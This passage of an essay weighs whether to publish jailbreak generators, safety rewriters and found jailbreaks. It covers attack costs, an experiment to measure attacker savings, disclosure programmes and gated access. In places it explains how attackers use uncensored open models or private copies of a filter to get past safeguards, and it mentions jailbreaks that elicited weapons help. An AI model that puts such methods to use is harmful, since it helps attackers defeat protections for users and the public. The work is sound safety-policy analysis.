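The rates after the edit count a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked, but ten well-chosen versions achieved about 85% of the full effect on average. TAR gave real protection here, but SEAM gave very little.

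An open model that doesn't refuse requests can also help with attacks on closed models. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests and to collect the details that a harmful answer should contain. An attacker could do the same without any published defence.

Open models are a poor substitute when only a more capable closed model can give the help an attacker wants. Published artifacts could matter more in those cases, especially for models that resist the public techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got even GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, but a strong attacker or a private copy of a filter could save someone a great deal of work against such models.

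### How to measure the saving

A randomised experiment could settle much of this. It might work as follows:

1. Choose an unpublished defence, and protect both an easy target and a difficult one with it.
2. Give every attacker the same public papers, open models and tools, and give randomly chosen groups one extra artifact each.
3. Record what each attacker spends before finding a universal jailbreak, including labour, computing, queries and replacement accounts. For attackers who give up, record that the cost was at least what they had spent.
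4. Have experts check the successes without knowing which artifact the attacker had.
5. Update the defence and repeat the experiment, to find out how long the saving lasts.

Automated attackers would make it practical to run many searches, but the experiment would also need human beginners and experts, because an artifact may save a beginner much more effort than it saves an expert.

The number of searches matters because luck strongly affects how soon an attacker succeeds. If each candidate has the same independent chance of working, the number of candidates tried per search has a standard deviation about equal to its mean. An experiment would then need about 33 successful searches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an artifact that halves that mean.

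At FAR.AI's estimated prices, 33 searches without an artifact would cost about $13,000 in queries for a typical area of harm on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, they would cost at least $470,000, if there is a universal jailbreak to find. The companies that own those models could run the experiment for less because they wouldn't pay retail prices for the queries.

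## What should be published, and what withheld?

A paper about an attack can help defenders fix a weakness and help attackers exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that the balance between these effects varies by field, depending largely on how fast defenders can fix the weakness and on who would have discovered it anyway. By that reasoning, researchers should usually publish safety rewriters in full, but share the weights of a strong jailbreak generator only with people who will use them to test or fix models. It is less clear whether they should publish the generator's code.

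There is a good case for publishing software bugs. Programmers can often fix one within weeks, users get the fix through updates, and there are so many bugs that attackers may well find the same one themselves. The case for publishing is weaker with physical locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

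Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits, which software updates can't change. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, relied on people trusting voices they know. The conclusion doesn't by itself justify secrecy, because it leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress.

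This reasoning applies only partly to jailbreaks. The weakness is in software, which a company that hosts its own model can update for every user at once. But developers sometimes block one wording of a jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness, and nobody can update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak for a hosted model is therefore somewhat like a software bug, while one for an open model is more like the master key.

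### GPT-2's staged release

The debate over publishing risky AI research intensified in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions. OpenAI feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers commonly tell a software maker about a bug before they tell the public.

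Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious person could do the same. One of them objected that in computer security, people who find software bugs often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months. But those people wait so that the bug can be patched. No similar fix was coming for fake news, so the comparison doesn't tell us much about how long OpenAI should have waited.

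Shevlane and Dafoe also doubt that copying a model proves that secrecy is useless. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 from its published description showed that capable people could do it, but not that everyone who might misuse the model could, or that many people would have had the original idea without the description.

Another common argument for publishing is that a different team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this, because if every team reasons that way, everything gets published. They suggest that each team ask what decision it would want the whole field to make.

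### Rewriters and generators compared

The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's main factors to the two tools. They wrote before either tool existed in its current form, so the entries extend their argument.

| Factor | Safety rewriter | Jailbreak generator |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Probably, at the small scale of current research | Yes for weak ones, probably not for one like GPT-Red |
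| What must attackers add? | Further training, or a company that uses the same rewriter | Very little |
| Can the other side use it? | Somewhat, as a practice target or a source of training pairs | Yes, because developers can train models on its attacks |
| Who can defend with it? | Anyone who runs a model | Mainly developers and testers |
| How fast can defenders respond to attacks on it or from it? | Quickly, if they can retrain the rewriter | Quickly for hosted models, but not for copies already downloaded |

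Rewriters and generators differ most in who can use them for defence. A small company that runs a chatbot could put a published rewriter in front of it without retraining anything, so a rewriter protects more people the more widely it spreads. A generator protects users only after somebody has used its attacks to improve a model or a filter. Relatively few organisations can do that for the most capable models, and the generator's owner can share it with them privately. Publishing a rewriter therefore adds a lot to its defensive value, while publishing a generator adds less and makes it available to every attacker.

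The exception is a rewriter that a company already relies on to block dangerous requests. In 2019, developers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and a detector for such articles. When they removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a private copy of a company's rewriter could filter prompts in the same way and send only those that got through. The company could publish how its rewriter works and how well it performs, but withhold the weights.

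Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to produce it themselves. This zone differs for each part of a release. An original idea mostly helps experts who hadn't thought of it, code helps people who couldn't write it from the paper, and weights help people who can't pay for training. For GPT-Red's weights, that last group would include nearly everyone outside the largest companies.

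### What developers have released

OpenAI published GPT-Red's method but, as The Next Web reports, won't release the model. Wallace and colleagues describe the training algorithm, the environments and the rewards, and they print examples of successful attacks. Many of the examples show an older model obeying the attack and GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, ignoring it. Anyone still using the older models doesn't have that protection. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that it disclosed the weaknesses in the vending machine agent, but it described the attack publicly while new safeguards were still in testing.

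Paulus and colleagues also advise researchers to keep AdvGame's attacker weights, attack prompts and training records in controlled settings, for authorised testing. But the same paper links to public code for training the attacker and defender together, which isn't strictly a contradiction because the advice doesn't mention code. Anyone with about $2,300 to rent hardware and the skill to run a large training job could produce a similar attacker, so withholding the weights mostly stops beginners.

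Self-RedTeam's developers went further, publishing their training code and providing trained models that Paulus and colleagues used for comparison. Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, so anyone who gets the defender also gets the attacker, whereas AdvGame's developers can publish the defender alone.

### Arguments for openness and restraint

The best reason to release strong attackers is that weak tests make defences look better than they are. Nasr and colleagues found this with 12 published defences. A university group that builds a safety rewriter can test it only with the attackers it can get. If the strongest ones stay inside companies, the group may in good faith report an attack success rate near zero for a defence that a better attacker would easily beat.

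Much of the evidence that GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection comes from tests with GPT-Red that nobody outside OpenAI can repeat. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red's high score doesn't make it better than people at everything, since people may find kinds of attack that it misses. Outsiders with access to GPT-Red could look for such attacks.

Outsiders mostly need to know whether the attacker beats a defence, and they don't need the attacker's weights for that. OpenAI could run GPT-Red on defences that other people submit and return only the scores. The submitters would then have to trust OpenAI, which competes with some of them, so a government institute or an independent nonprofit might be a better host.

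A team that withholds a jailbreak generator can still release it later, when developers have fixed or retired most of the models it beats, but a team that has released the weights can't get them back. Supporters of openness can reply that attackers already have public techniques and open models that don't refuse. This is a good argument for releasing small generators, which add little to what attackers have, but a much weaker one for releasing a generator that beats models that resist public techniques.

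Secrecy also has a drawback that counts of attacks don't measure. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness lets outsiders see what research a laboratory is doing, which they need to hold it to account. Publishing the method keeps only some of this benefit.

### Are more jailbreak papers worth writing?

*Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay on the machine learning conference site ICLR Blogposts, objects to most jailbreak research because it is repetitive. Many papers slightly change a known type of attack and report a success rate a few points higher. The essay compares this to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for small improvements. As evidence, it notes that researchers still test defences with GCG, the original gradient-based attack, rather than its slightly better successors.

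The author would accept papers that break a model or defence with a serious claim to be robust, or that study new kinds of system, such as agents. Another fictional scenario, another way of encoding a request, or a small change that gets an old attack past a patch wouldn't qualify. By this standard, a generator that beats a defence whose developers reported near-perfect results might be worth a paper, but one that gains five points against an old version of Llama isn't.

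The essay also includes objections from colleagues. Some say that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should help judge it. Others say that even minor papers train people who may later make larger discoveries. The author largely agrees that newcomers are valuable, but would rather they started on more promising problems. Another objection is that models are getting more robust. The author thinks most of this progress comes from complicated, closed systems, which make it harder for outsiders to learn whether the underlying problem has been solved.

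This argument is about scientific value, and an argument about danger would lead to different advice. A paper with a slightly better version of a known attack is of little use to researchers or attackers, while a paper that breaks a well-defended model for the first time is far more useful to both. The papers that the essay recommends therefore need the most care over when and how to publish the details.

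### How researchers justify offensive tools

Researchers often mention that others could misuse their tools, but less often do anything about it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) audited 54 papers on hacking agents, which use a language model to choose and carry out attacks on computers. Developers of these agents face much the same decision about release as developers of jailbreak generators.

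| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment itself, for example by isolating the agent | 91% |
| The possibility of misuse | 57% |
| Public source code | 39% |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Offensive prompts, without the full code | 11% |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 7% |
| An explicit weighing of harms and benefits, with a decision | 7% |

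Most of the papers (72%) justified the work mainly by citing a shortage of human security testers or the need for wider access to security testing, while 15% said that it would prepare defenders. The shortage argument has a weakness, since a tool that lets less skilled people test a network also lets them attack one.

Happe and Cito could record only what the papers reported. Some teams may have kept their code private for safety without saying so, since 43% of the papers didn't mention availability. Even if every unreleased tool counts as a precaution, along with general advice such as keeping systems updated, only 70% of the papers included any measure against misuse.

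Among papers that released code or prompts, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of the others. Teams that released this material may have felt more need to explain themselves.

### Conference rules

Security conferences now ask authors to deal with these questions. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six of them: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, IEEE EuroS&P, ACM CCS, NDSS and ACM AsiaCCS. All six can reject a paper that doesn't comply. USENIX Security and IEEE S&P require an ethics section in every paper. Only 37% of the audited papers had one.

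USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Authors must say who could be affected, weigh the harms against the benefits, and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the risks or list the ones that remain. NDSS tells authors to anticipate harm from publishing the work as well as from doing it. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give only a sentence or two of guidance.

Happe and Cito doubt that such rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by writing about risks. None of the rules they compare makes authors withhold code or weights. They want conferences to ask directly about release terms and advice for defenders. For a jailbreak generator, a useful rule might have authors state which parts they are releasing, which current models it can jailbreak, and whether their developers have had time to respond.

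Disclosure to developers seems to get little attention at present. Nine of the 54 papers described getting around a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's developer.

### Reporting the jailbreaks a generator finds

A team that withholds its generator still has to decide what to do with the jailbreaks it has found. Publishing one before the developer fixes it could help attackers, but keeping quiet leaves the weakness in place. Telling the developer privately is the obvious solution, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this is often difficult. Both have found and reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well, but from the researcher's side.

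As of August 2026, they write, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any real route for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement stops them from disclosing even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents.

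Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons and forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also found that Google's forms let users report a single bad answer but have nowhere to describe a method of attack.

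In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them for negligence. That is possible, but an overworked safety team could also explain the lack of a reply.

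#### Non-disclosure agreements

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a working jailbreak for a dangerous subject is itself dangerous. But the confidentiality agreements have no clear end, and a researcher who reports an attack to one developer under a broad agreement may not be free to warn other companies. Jailbreak generators make this problem worse, because attacks trained against one model often work on others.

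Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let developers keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and any other developer whose models were affected.

Anthropic already runs something similar for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. It set up a separate channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over the model's hacking abilities. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel doesn't pay for submissions and covers only cyber jailbreaks for that model.

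#### Severity ratings

Developers decide for themselves how serious each jailbreak is, often by criteria they don't publish. They have a reason to rate jailbreaks low, because a serious one is bad publicity. Because their criteria differ, one company may treat a jailbreak as urgent while another does almost nothing about it.

Anthropic has published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar scales for other dangers, detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. Under their proposal, researchers who disagreed with a rating could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leaders approved, and the decision would be counted in published statistics.

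Whether a delay before publication is useful also depends on whether the jailbreak can be fixed. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by their having a feasible technical fix. It counts universal jailbreaks among these but treats most other problems with a model's behaviour separately. A short delay won't achieve much if Google is right that jailbreaks take years of work to fix, but a few weeks or months could be enough for many of them if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right.

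### FLARE-AI and a clearing house

Even a researcher who is free to warn every developer may not have the time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to replace those forms with one report. It asks between six and about 30 questions, depending on the problem, then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The reporter chooses the recipients from a list that the tool generates from the answers.

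*FLARE-AI* (2026), the accompanying paper, draws on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and on advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including Anthropic and Google. When the tool launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

One place to report AI flaws is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's staff will review the reports and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with every affected company. They can also give a flaw a standard public identifier, as they do for software bugs.

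Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent clearing house for jailbreaks. It would check who is submitting a report, rate the jailbreak on a common scale, and tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited period for fixes, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund the developers supply, and release statistics on how long each fix took. Longpre and Appel (2025) had already proposed a similar body, a Disclosure Coordination Center, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

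A clearing house would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, including some that nobody had fixed yet, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It also couldn't make developers act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to take part, though they expect pressure from regulators and the threat of lawsuits to encourage developers to join.

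Reporting systems suit a person who has found one flaw, but a jailbreak generator can find thousands of jailbreaks in a day. If the generator produces mostly one style of attack, nearly all of them may exploit the same weakness. A useful report would group the jailbreaks by technique and include a few examples of each, with success rates and the models affected. A developer that can retrain its model might find access to the generator more useful than any list, because the developer could test each fix against new attacks.

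### Between full release and secrecy

Under *gated access*, only approved people receive the sensitive parts. For several months, Grover's developers sent the larger model only to researchers who asked by email. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and models with some protections removed, so the institute could look for weaknesses. The owner of a generator could make similar arrangements with other developers and independent testers.

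Every extra copy of the weights makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking them in a year, sharing with 50 recipients would give about a 40% chance of at least one leak. Letting people use the generator on its owner's computers avoids most of this risk and lets the owner record what they do. But someone still has to decide who gets access. Happe and Cito warn that such decisions raise questions of fairness, and a student with no well-known employer may find it hard to get approval.

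Delaying publication works best for a particular jailbreak in a hosted model, because the researcher can publish after the developer fixes it. Delay works less well for a generator, which will probably find new jailbreaks after developers fix the old ones. Before releasing a generator, researchers could sensibly test whether it still jailbreaks current models after their developers have had a chance to train against it. Open models need separate consideration because some people will keep using the old versions.

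OpenAI *published the method without the weights* for GPT-Red. This lets other researchers criticise the design and build on it. Withholding the weights offers real protection when training is expensive, but little when a few thousand dollars and public code are enough to produce the same thing. For generators that cheap to train, whether to release the code matters more than whether to release the weights. A team could publish the algorithm and its results, and share a ready-to-run attacker only on request.

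A team can publish the defender without the attacker whenever the two are separate models, and this suits safety rewriters particularly well. The team could release the rewriter, its training code and its tests on harmless questions, along with any jailbreaks already public. If it had trained a strong generator to improve the rewriter, it could withhold the generator but let approved testers use it to check the results. It should also withhold any judge with expert knowledge of weapons.
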